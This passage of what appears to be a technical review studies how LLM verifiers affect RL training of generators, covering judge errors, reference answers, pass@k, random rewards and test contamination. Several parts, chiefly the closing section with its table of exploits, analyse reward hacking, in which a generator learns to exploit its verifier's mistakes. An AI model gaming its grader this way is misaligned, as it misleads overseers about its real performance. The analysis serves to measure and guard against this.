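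The two studies also turn verdicts into rewards differently. One mistaken verdict on a mathematical answer reverses the whole reward, while a rubric averages many verdicts. Suppose a verifier judges everything with 80% accuracy and makes random, independent errors. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it scores the correct one higher 64% of the time, gives both the same score 32% of the time and reverses them 4% of the time. If it instead scores two essays on twelve equal criteria, and one essay meets nine and the other three, it scores the better essay higher about 94% of the time. For essays that meet seven and five criteria, this falls to about 64%. Rubrics therefore offer some protection against random errors when answers differ clearly, but none when the verifier errs in the same direction on every criterion for a certain kind of answer.

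The range of verifiers also matters. Plesner and colleagues chose 12 general-purpose models after a screening, and most of them could apply a rubric reasonably well. The mathematics experiment compares fixed rules, a small model that checks final answers without written reasoning, and a large model that reasons. The medical study found similar damage where it included similarly weak verifiers.

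## Checking that the verifier uses what it is given

If a drug trial finds no benefit at any dose, the drug may be useless or the patients may not have taken their pills, and a blood test can distinguish the two. Experiments on verifiers need a similar check. The assigned dose is the knowledge the experimenter supplies, and the delivered dose is how much of that knowledge affects the verifier's scores. A simple check is to have the verifier mark the same answers with and without the extra knowledge and measure how much its Youden index $J$ rises.

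The two doses can differ a lot. Suppose a judge already knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. The experimenter supplies references for a random share $c$ of all the questions, and the judge makes use of a reference it needs with probability $u$. If it marks perfectly whenever it knows or uses the right answer, its average Youden index is

$$J = k + (1-k)\,c\,u$$

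With $k = 0.7$ and $u = 0.5$, going from no references to a complete answer key raises $J$ only from 0.70 to 0.85. Because the verdicts improve only modestly, the generator's gains may look flat even if it learns readily from better verdicts. The remedy is a better prompt or a different judge if $u$ is low, and harder questions if $k$ is high. The nearly flat result that Aggarwal and colleagues got in mathematics is informative largely because they also measured how much the references improved their judges.

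### Swapping the reference

To test whether judges follow a false reference, Lee and colleagues drew about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA. For each question they had the original answer and a false one, and GPT-4o wrote a candidate response stating each. The judge saw one reference and one response, and had to mark the response against the reference. One question asks what Iceland is made up of a series of, and its four combinations have these correct verdicts:

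| Reference shown | Response says "volcanoes" | Response says "glaciers" |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes (original) | Correct | Incorrect |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Incorrect | Correct |

With either reference, one of the two responses matches it and the other doesn't. If the judge accepts a share $m$ of the matching responses and a share $n$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{m + (1 - n)}{2}$$

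The accuracy gap is $A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{swapped}}$, where the subscript shows which reference the judge saw. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

"Glaciers" is a plausible swap, written by GPT-5 to sound reasonable. A random swap takes another answer of the same type from the dataset, which can produce absurdities such as 126 University of California campuses. Lee and colleagues kept only false answers that the judges did not believe. They tested 13 judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows six of them on SciQ with random swaps. All figures except $J$ are percentages:

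| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the response that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the true response, which doesn't match | $J$ with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 18.8 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 0.00 |
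| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 | −0.30 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% by rejecting about 86% of all responses, not by guessing at random. A judge that ignored the reference and graded only from its own knowledge would have accepted every true response and scored 0%. GPT-4o seems to require that a response agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which almost no response can do. As a verifier for GRPO, it would leave many groups with no accepted answers, and therefore no training signal. Qwen2.5-72B comes closer to ignoring the reference, and would more often reward the answer that matches its own knowledge than the one in the key.

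Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more reliable, and within the Qwen family some larger models have larger gaps. But GPT-5's gap was only 2.3 points, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a gap of 13.8 points in its reasoning version and 49.3 in its ordinary version. Training a model to reason may therefore narrow the gap, even though asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning widened its gap from 48.7 points with the standard prompt to 66.2. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases from the random-swap tests in which written reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had cited its own knowledge against the reference.

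The problem is probably smaller than in these results when the experimenter supplies true references. A true reference conflicts with the judge's belief only where the judge is mistaken, and the judge may hold mistaken beliefs less firmly than well-established school science. The gap was smaller when the swapped-in name was obscure and when the question concerned a fast-changing fact.

In another test, on NQ-Open, Lee and colleagues kept only the questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap in performance between original and swapped references nearly vanished. They read this as evidence that judges mark reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs. But the judges also did about as well with the original references, which contradicted their own answers. Perhaps they recognised the right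 answer when they saw it, or their own answers had only been guesses.

A judge's own knowledge can override the information it is given, most easily where the judge feels sure. A judge given no information still has its own knowledge, so the experimenter has to measure the zero-dose condition like any other.

### The same references under different prompts

Shi and colleagues compared ways of presenting a reference before they trained any generators. Eleven open models, all less capable than GPT-4o, chose the better of two responses, and the measure was how often they agreed with human annotators. The averages cover five datasets, with margins of error of about 1.5 points:

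| Instructions to the judge | Who wrote the reference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria | No reference | 73.7 |
| Basic prompt | The judge itself | 73.3 |
| Same basic prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0 |
| Choose the response more like the reference | GPT-4o | 77.7 |
| Detailed criteria, with guidance on using the reference | GPT-4o | 79.1 |

Replacing the judges' own references with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model, added 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Telling the judges how to use GPT-4o's references added another 5.1 points. An experimenter who had tried only the basic prompt could have concluded that GPT-4o's knowledge did not help these judges.

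Most of the improvement seems to depend on having the reference. The last prompt also asks about factual accuracy and padding, which could have helped without a reference, but the prompt in the first row covers similar criteria and got 73.7. Some of the gain may still come from preferring responses that look like GPT-4o's rather than from knowledge. The last prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference, and the prompt that asks mainly for similarity in meaning and style did nearly as well. Running the same instructions with a sham reference would help separate the two effects.

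### Correct, irrelevant and wrong references

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of references of different quality. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full model answers, which took about an hour each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a standard test whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of those 40 answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so they rewrote them. An experimenter who used the originals would have given the verifier a smaller dose of correct knowledge than intended.

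Human experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models also served as judges, each with several kinds of reference. Agreement is Cohen's kappa (0 is chance), and the margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08. The comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference shown to the judge | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
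| Written by GPT-4o and checked by experts | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The reference from a different question is close to a sham reference, although a judge can easily notice that it doesn't belong. It made no measurable difference, so a real reference helps because of its content, not because the judge has extra text. The checked GPT-4o references did almost as well as the human ones, which suggests that whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it.

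Wrong references lowered agreement well below its level with no reference, mainly because judges rejected correct responses. A judge that followed the wrong references completely would have rejected nearly everything and scored about zero, so the agreement of 0.21 suggests that judges sometimes overruled the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found a few such cases, but most of the acceptances that looked correct were errors.

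Self-written references help a judge least on the questions it answers incorrectly, which is where it most needs help. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had not. *Do Before You Judge* reports the same pattern and adds that, when the judge's own answer is right, the reference mainly helps it catch incorrect responses, which judges otherwise tend to accept.

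Even a correct reference can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that yes/no marking against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. In a set of 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that human annotators judged correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Anyone who checks a verifier against the same answer key it uses will count these rejections as correct verdicts and overestimate the delivered dose.

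The problem is worse when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge and prompt fixed and varied only the material the judge saw. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag, with chance at 0.5. A reference helped the judge on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, a correct reference summary did not help, and balanced accuracy was 0.552 with it and 0.565 without. Seeing the article raised the judge's precision, but adding the reference summary beside it removed 82% of that gain.

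Kumar and colleagues also varied the amount of source material. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of the recall it achieved with all of it. Relevance matters more than quantity, so a retrieval experiment that assigned 11%, 50% and 100% of the documents might deliver almost the same dose at all three levels and produce a flat curve. A plausible but wrong document of the same length is not a neutral control, because it raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

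### Different errors from a stronger generator

A verifier can also become less accurate without changing, because training changes the answers it marks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models mark one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. They measured the true positive rate (the share of correct answers the verifier accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

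As the generators became stronger, verifiers accepted slightly more of the correct answers but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

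$J$ is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, so it can't exceed the true negative rate. So the same verifier has a $J$ of at most 0.68 on the weaker generator's answers and at most 0.17 on the stronger one's. Under the assumptions of the earlier table of accuracies after training, a question that starts at 10% accuracy would end at 72% at most with the first value and 20% at most with the second.

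This comparison is between different generators, not the start and end of one training run. Zhou and colleagues used problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the fall is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Part of the fall could still come from faulty labels. A strong generator makes few real mistakes, so correct answers that the answer key wrongly marks incorrect would make up a larger share of its "wrong" answers, and a verifier would be right to accept them.

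There is less direct evidence from training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a weak medical judge in which the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In a run that used majority votes as the answer key, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. For verifiers with trusted references, Gupta and Joshi treat the shift as a hypothesis.

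If references protect a verifier from this decline, the same references will be a larger dose late in training than early on. Suppose a verifier with references stays at $J = 0.8$. The references might add as little as 0.12 to its unaided $J$ on the weaker generator's answers, but they would add at least 0.63 on the stronger generator's. A single measurement before training would miss most of the dose that the references provide later.

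Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept fewer correct answers as problems get harder, while their ability to reject wrong answers shows no clear trend. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of these results, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers without references tend to solve the problem themselves and use their own unchecked solution as the reference. On hard problems that solution is often wrong, and such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on the hard set.

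A stronger verifier doesn't always solve this. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at marking. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy improved at first, then levelled off at around 0.65. Varying capability could therefore deliver a real dose on the medium problems but almost none on the hard ones, where the generator has the most to learn.

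### Measuring the delivered dose

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates, or $J$ with a margin of error, on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training. For a dose-response experiment, this means saving answers from both points and having an independent marker grade them. Every version of the verifier then marks the same saved answers, including the versions with no references, a sham reference and the full key. The delivered dose at each point in training is the verifier's $J$ with a real reference minus its $J$ with a sham.

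The sample doesn't need to be huge. With $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct answers, drawn independently, the standard error of $J$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{n_w} + \frac{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}{n_c}}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. At rates of 30% and 20%, 200 answers of each kind give a 95% margin of about 0.08 either way. This is enough to detect a large difference between two doses, and using the same answers at both doses usually makes the comparison more precise.

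Averaging over all the questions can be badly misleading, however. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 10% of the time on the hard half. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy questions and rejects every answer to the hard ones accepts 90% of all correct answers and 10% of all wrong ones, so its overall $J$ is 0.8. But it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it provides no training signal for GRPO. The rates have to be calculated separately for each difficulty level, and ideally for each question.

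The hardest questions take the most computation to check. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time, collecting 200 correct answers takes about 20,000 attempts. An experimenter can use correct answers from a stronger model instead, but Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept those slightly more readily, so the measured false-negative rate would probably be a little too low.

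## Telling new knowledge from better recall in the generator

Even if the extra knowledge clearly changes the verifier's scores, the generator's test results may have risen because it learned new facts, became better at recalling facts it already had, or learned to write its answers in a form that scores well.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, show how large the last effect can be. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers, on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with no documents to consult. An answer identical to the reference earned 1, a longer answer containing it earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0, with a small penalty for bad formatting. They then marked the tests in two ways. Exact match requires the answer to be the same as an accepted one. For extracted recall, GPT-5-mini picks a single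 answer out of the response, which counts if it contains an accepted one. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Extracted recall, before | Extracted recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the gain is 27.1 points under exact match but 9.9 under extracted recall, so most of the exact-match gain reflects learning to state the answer in the expected form. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, the gain is statistically significant under exact match but not under extracted recall.

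The remaining 9.9 points need not come from new facts either. Before any training, the same model scored 45.2% on TriviaQA when it had to answer without reasoning, 60.1% with its usual reasoning, and 61.2% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Its weights were the same each time, and so was its stored knowledge.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found a similar effect with medical codes. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right description for 54.1% of the codes when it answered directly, and for 71.7% when the prompt told it to work down the classification first, from chapter to category to code. The questions were multiple-choice, so remembering the right chapter can eliminate some options. A verifier that rewarded correct answers could teach the model to work through the classification without being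 prompted, and its score would rise by many points even if it learned no new codes.

### Measuring what the generator already had

Comparing pass@k before and after training shows whether the generator could already produce the answers. For each question, the experimenter draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and estimates

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. A question with one correct answer in 128 samples has a pass@1 of 0.8%, a pass@16 of 12.5% and a pass@64 of 50%. The sampling settings should match those used in training, because they determine which answers the verifier receives.

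The trained generator may have learned something new if it outperforms the untrained one however many samples both draw. If the untrained one catches up, it probably knew the answers already, unless they are short enough to guess. For example, a model that guesses evenly among the 365 dates of the year has a pass@256 of about 50%. One way to detect guessing is to count how often a decoy, such as a nearby wrong date, appears in the same samples. If the decoy appears as often as the right date, the model was guessing.

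The same samples give the base coverage of each question. Even a gain on questions with no correct samples may come from answers the generator already had but almost never produced, rather than from answers it learned in training.

The choice of test questions can separate new knowledge from better recall. If training included a question about when a treaty was signed, a reworded question about the same date tests whether the generator learned the fact, while questions about other treaties test whether its recall improved in general. Asking which treaty was signed on that date is a harder test, and a generator that fails it may still have learned the fact. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question.

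The cleanest test uses facts that the generator can't have seen in its original training, either because the experimenter invented them or because they date from after that training. The generator can't recall an invented treaty, so any accuracy above the guessing rate must have come from the experiment's training. Real recent events are more natural, but the generator can sometimes predict them, and developers don't always disclose exactly when a model's training data ends.

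The main experiments on reinforcement learning and factual recall use no invented or recent facts, and they test the generator on different facts from the ones in training. This makes them good tests of recall, but they could hardly detect whether the generator had learned answers from the verifier, because they don't test the facts that the verifier had answers to.

### Recalling facts without reasoning

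In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions in a few words, without reasoning or documents. Qwen2.5-72B compared each attempt with the reference answer and scored it 1 or 0, and these scores were the rewards for GRPO training. To keep the training facts out of the tests, they searched for similar questions across the training and test sets and had a language model decide whether they asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches.

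They also tried two kinds of imitation, one using the reference answers and the other using the model's own correct answers, collected afresh in each round. These are average accuracies for the three models, in percent:

| Test | Before training | Imitating references | Imitating own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
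| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The large gain on Natural Questions probably didn't come from the answer key, which covered different facts, or from the judge's own knowledge. When Yang and colleagues trained larger generators from the same family, the gain was 12.7 points for the 7B model and 15.0 points for the 72B model, which is the same size as the judge. If the gain had come from the judge's knowledge, it should have shrunk as the generator approached the judge's size.

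The pass@k curves point to better recall. With one or two samples, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, most of the difference between them had gone.

Yang and colleagues then took the Natural Questions test questions that each untrained model had answered wrongly and grouped them by how many of 128 samples were correct. Training corrected about 84% of the questions with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6% to 13% of those with none. Recall therefore improved most on questions where the generator already often produced the correct answer, as one would expect if training mainly reorders the answers it can already give.

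Some answers in the last group were probably rare before training rather than absent, since the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% after 128 failures in a row. Others may have been there all along in a wording the judge rejected. In a sample of the models' answers from before training, human annotators accepted 11 of the 55 that the judge had marked wrong. If training changed the wording, the judge would count such a question as newly correct.

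Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of questions, grouped by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct. Training on questions with no correct samples produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 70% for questions with 3 to 64 correct samples and 31% for questions with more than 64.

This is possible because rare successes add up over a large training set. Each run went through the questions eight times and sampled five answers per question each time, so every question got 40 attempts. With 1,800 questions and a success rate of one in a thousand attempts, a run would produce about 72 correct answers to reinforce.

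The average reward on these questions started near zero and climbed steadily, so the generator was learning to answer at least some of the questions whose answers the verifier held. Yang and colleagues interpret this as recovery of suppressed knowledge, but some of the improvement could equally be learning by elimination. Testing reworded versions of those questions, along with decoys in the original samples, would help distinguish the two explanations.

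When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with an exact-match rule but kept the same reference answers, the average gain on Natural Questions fell from 14.4 points to 2.3. They attribute the drop to scarcer rewards, since the rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. A dose-response experiment that used exact matching could easily produce a nearly flat curve and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that references don't help recall.

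### Training on facts the model could not produce

Zhang and colleagues went further in separating the training facts from the tested ones. For each PopQA question, they counted how often the subject and the answer appear close together in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. They then picked questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly in all three attempts. The subject and answer never appear close together for the 731 training questions, but do so more than 100 times for each of the 208 test questions. The training questions also covered different types of fact (directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors) from the test questions (composers, parents, capitals and several others).

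The model got 21 of the 208 test questions right (10.1%) after reinforcement learning, but only two after imitating the training answers. On test questions chosen in the same way, a 30-billion-parameter model got 7.05% right after reinforcement learning and 0.64% after imitation.

To find what caused the gain, Zhang and colleagues varied how the 8B model's training answers were produced. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers gave 2.4% when they were all sampled once at the start, and 9.6% when the model kept producing new ones throughout training. GRPO with a fixed set of answers gave 3.4%. Fresh samples therefore accounted for most of the gain, and learning from wrong answers added little. Yang and colleagues found that imitating fresh correct answers did much worse than GRPO, perhaps because they refreshed the answers once per round rather than for every batch.

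The starting score is 0% partly because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the model had missed three times in a row. A model that gets a question right 20% of the time has a 51% chance of missing it three times in a row, so the untrained model would probably have got a few right on a fourth try. The two correct answers after imitation suggest that this effect is small, although imitation may itself have harmed recall.

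Guessing is a bigger concern. The generator was rewarded for any response that contained an accepted answer, and responses could run to 10,000 tokens, so it could increase its reward by naming several candidates. If the test used the same check, some of the 10.1% may come from longer lists of guesses. Ma and Hewitt had GPT-5-mini extract a single answer to prevent this.

The model must sometimes have answered questions about the "unseen" training facts correctly, or GRPO would have had no successes to learn from. Lucky guesses may have provided much of the early reward, since 161 of the questions ask for a genre, which has few plausible answers. Dolma is also not Qwen3's training corpus, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts only approximate what a model was trained on.

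Even at face value, the model still failed to recall about 90% of these well-documented facts after training. The facts it did recall had probably appeared many times in its pretraining data, and they fell in categories where the verifier had supplied no answers. This is good evidence that training improved access to stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that any knowledge came from the verifier.

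SimpleQA is the clearest case of questions that the base model almost never gets right. Yang and colleagues trained the generator on 2,000 SimpleQA questions, but average accuracy on other questions from the set stayed at about 4%. Practice in recalling facts doesn't seem to help when the model knows almost none of the facts being tested. Because the training questions ask for different facts, this result doesn't show whether the generator learned the answers to those 2,000 questions.

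### Gains from random rewards

The recall experiments compare reinforcement learning with other kinds of training, but not with reinforcement learning on uninformative rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in mathematics in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a virtual coin toss to give each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with 78.5% after training with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite these gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. Rewarding any answer in the required box, right or wrong, added 13.8 points.

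A coin toss has a Youden index $J$ of zero, so it serves as a zero dose. An experimenter who measured only the run with correct rewards would credit the answer key with 29.1 points, although that run beat the zero dose by only 7.7. That 7.7-point gap also leaves little room for a series of verifiers between the two to show a slope.

The effect depends heavily on the generator. The general-purpose 7B version of Qwen2.5 also improved a good deal with several of the uninformative rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse. The effect also depends on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models, rewards other than the correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

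Researchers offer three main explanations, which predict different things about a dose-response curve.

#### Clipping

GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push in no particular direction on average, but the limit lets common words gain more than rare ones. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that training therefore strengthens whatever the generator already tends to do.

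One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of the solution, even though nothing runs the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about two-thirds of the gain from random rewards.

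With clipping switched off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although individual runs went up or down by chance. The code habit doesn't explain all the gains either. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for using the box stopped helping, but a reward for matching incorrect answers still helped on MATH-500.

If clipping is responsible for the zero-dose gain, that gain comes from the training algorithm, and every dose has to use the same clipping settings. Subtracting the zero-dose gain from the gains at other doses is only approximately right, because the run with correct rewards evidently didn't just add a fixed amount to what the run with random rewards had learned. With correct rewards, the use of code rose sharply and then gradually fell as the model improved at reasoning in words.

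#### Contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of the text of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly.

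They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new, computer-generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards improved the model steadily, taking it beyond the untrained model's estimated ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same explanation, hypothesizing that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

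Some of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format severely reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning results, and argue that training should at least beat a standard prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

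Contamination probably inflates the MATH-500 figures, but it can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues saw some large gains on computer-generated arithmetic, where no stored answers exist. They also replaced the questions with random strings of tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded them. Evidently the prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce, even when there is no problem to solve.

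If the test has leaked into the generators' pretraining data, their dose-response curve may be steep on new questions but nearly flat on the leaked ones, because even a useless verifier prompts the model to retrieve the answers. To check for a leak, the experimenter can ask the model to complete truncated test questions before training it with the verifier. If the model succeeds, the experimenter should rely on the new questions.

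#### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derive a limit on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the generator's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also report that random rewards improve Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't explain those gains. They instead link the benefit to how capable the generator already is.

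Wu and colleagues reject this explanation because a strong model should have improved on their new arithmetic problems too. But a model can be strong at competition mathematics without being strong at long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and Qwen2.5's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased. The new problems were a different type from those in MATH-500, as well as newer, so comparing results on the two sets can't cleanly separate contamination from strength.

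If the zero-dose result depends on the generator's strength, it needs to be measured separately for each generator. Stronger generators would also tend to have flatter dose-response curves, because they gain more at the zero dose and have less room to improve beyond it. A weak generator could then appear to gain more knowledge from the verifier than a strong one, when only their baselines differ.

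Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one explanation may well be right. Under all three explanations, the zero-dose gain comes from what the generator already had, since a coin toss contains no knowledge of mathematics. Nobody has established how large this gain is for factual recall. It may be small, given the 2.3-point gain with exact matching in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. But that run had few successful groups to learn from, while coin tosses would produce an update for almost every question.

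### An independent marker

If the verifier also marks the final test, its mistakes affect the result twice. During training, the generator learns to write answers that the verifier accepts, and at the test it gets credit for having learned this. With $a$ for the generator's true accuracy, a marker reports

$$m = a(1 - \rho^-) + (1 - a)\rho^+$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the marker's false-positive and false-negative rates on that generator's answers. If the rates stay constant, the reported gain is the true gain multiplied by $J$. If training changes them, the reported score can rise with no change in $a$.

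Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in both training and testing, and recognised the risk that a generator could learn to exploit it. They had people and several other models mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it, taken from two of the generators on two of the tests. The judge never accepted an answer that these annotators rejected, and its agreement with them rose from 89% before training to 95% after. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking, because a generator that exploited the judge should have lowered the agreement.

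Their counts also allow a less reassuring reading. These are the numbers of answers that each marker accepted:

| Marker | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the training judge | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

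The training judge rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers before training and 5 of the 64 after it, so the number of correct answers it accepted rose by 14, while the annotators' count rose by 8. The generators may have learned to phrase correct answers in a way that the judge recognises. That would be legitimate, and users might even prefer the new wording, but it isn't better recall. With samples this small, the difference of six could easily be due to chance. About 620 answers from each stage would reduce the margin of error on that difference to 3 points.

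DeepSeek-V3.2 was not used in training, yet its scores show the same gain as the training judge's. So a marker can be formally independent and still share the verifier's biases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more models to a panel of markers may therefore help much less than it seems. A generator can also learn to fool a marker it never trained with.

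The effect of a bias shared by the verifier and the marker on a dose-response curve depends on whether the bias has a stronger or weaker effect at different doses. Suppose both prefer full names to surnames. If the generator learns this preference equally well from every version of the verifier, all the scores rise by a similar amount and the doses can still be compared. But if the preference comes from the reference answers, which always give full names, the generator will learn it better at higher doses. The curve then rises even if the generator recalls no more facts than before. Using a different model as marker doesn't help if its answer key is written in the same style.

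If the verifier and the marker share a false belief, the test can count an error as new knowledge. For example, if both have the same wrong date for a treaty, a generator that learns that date appears to have gained knowledge. The marker therefore needs a separately checked answer key that lists acceptable alternatives. People should also mark a random sample of answers from every dose without knowing which dose each came from.

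## When the better verifier is only harder to exploit

A generator in training can learn to exploit its verifier's mistakes, and a verifier with more knowledge usually makes fewer of them. The generator may therefore end up better only because there were fewer mistakes to exploit. The dose-response curve would then rise, and an independent marker would confirm that the gain was real, even though no knowledge had passed to the generator.

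A verifier can look excellent before training and still fail this way. Suppose 20% of a generator's answers to a question are correct, and one in a thousand is a wrong answer with some feature that the verifier always accepts. The verifier also accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects all other wrong ones, so its Youden index is about 0.9. The table applies the earlier formula for the penalised optimum, using each answer's average score as its reward. A smaller $\beta$ means harder training:

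| Training pressure ($1/\beta$) | Correct answers | Exploits | Verifier's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.8% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | 0.90 |
| 40 | 79% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 0.97 |
| 80 | 6% | 94% | 0.99 |

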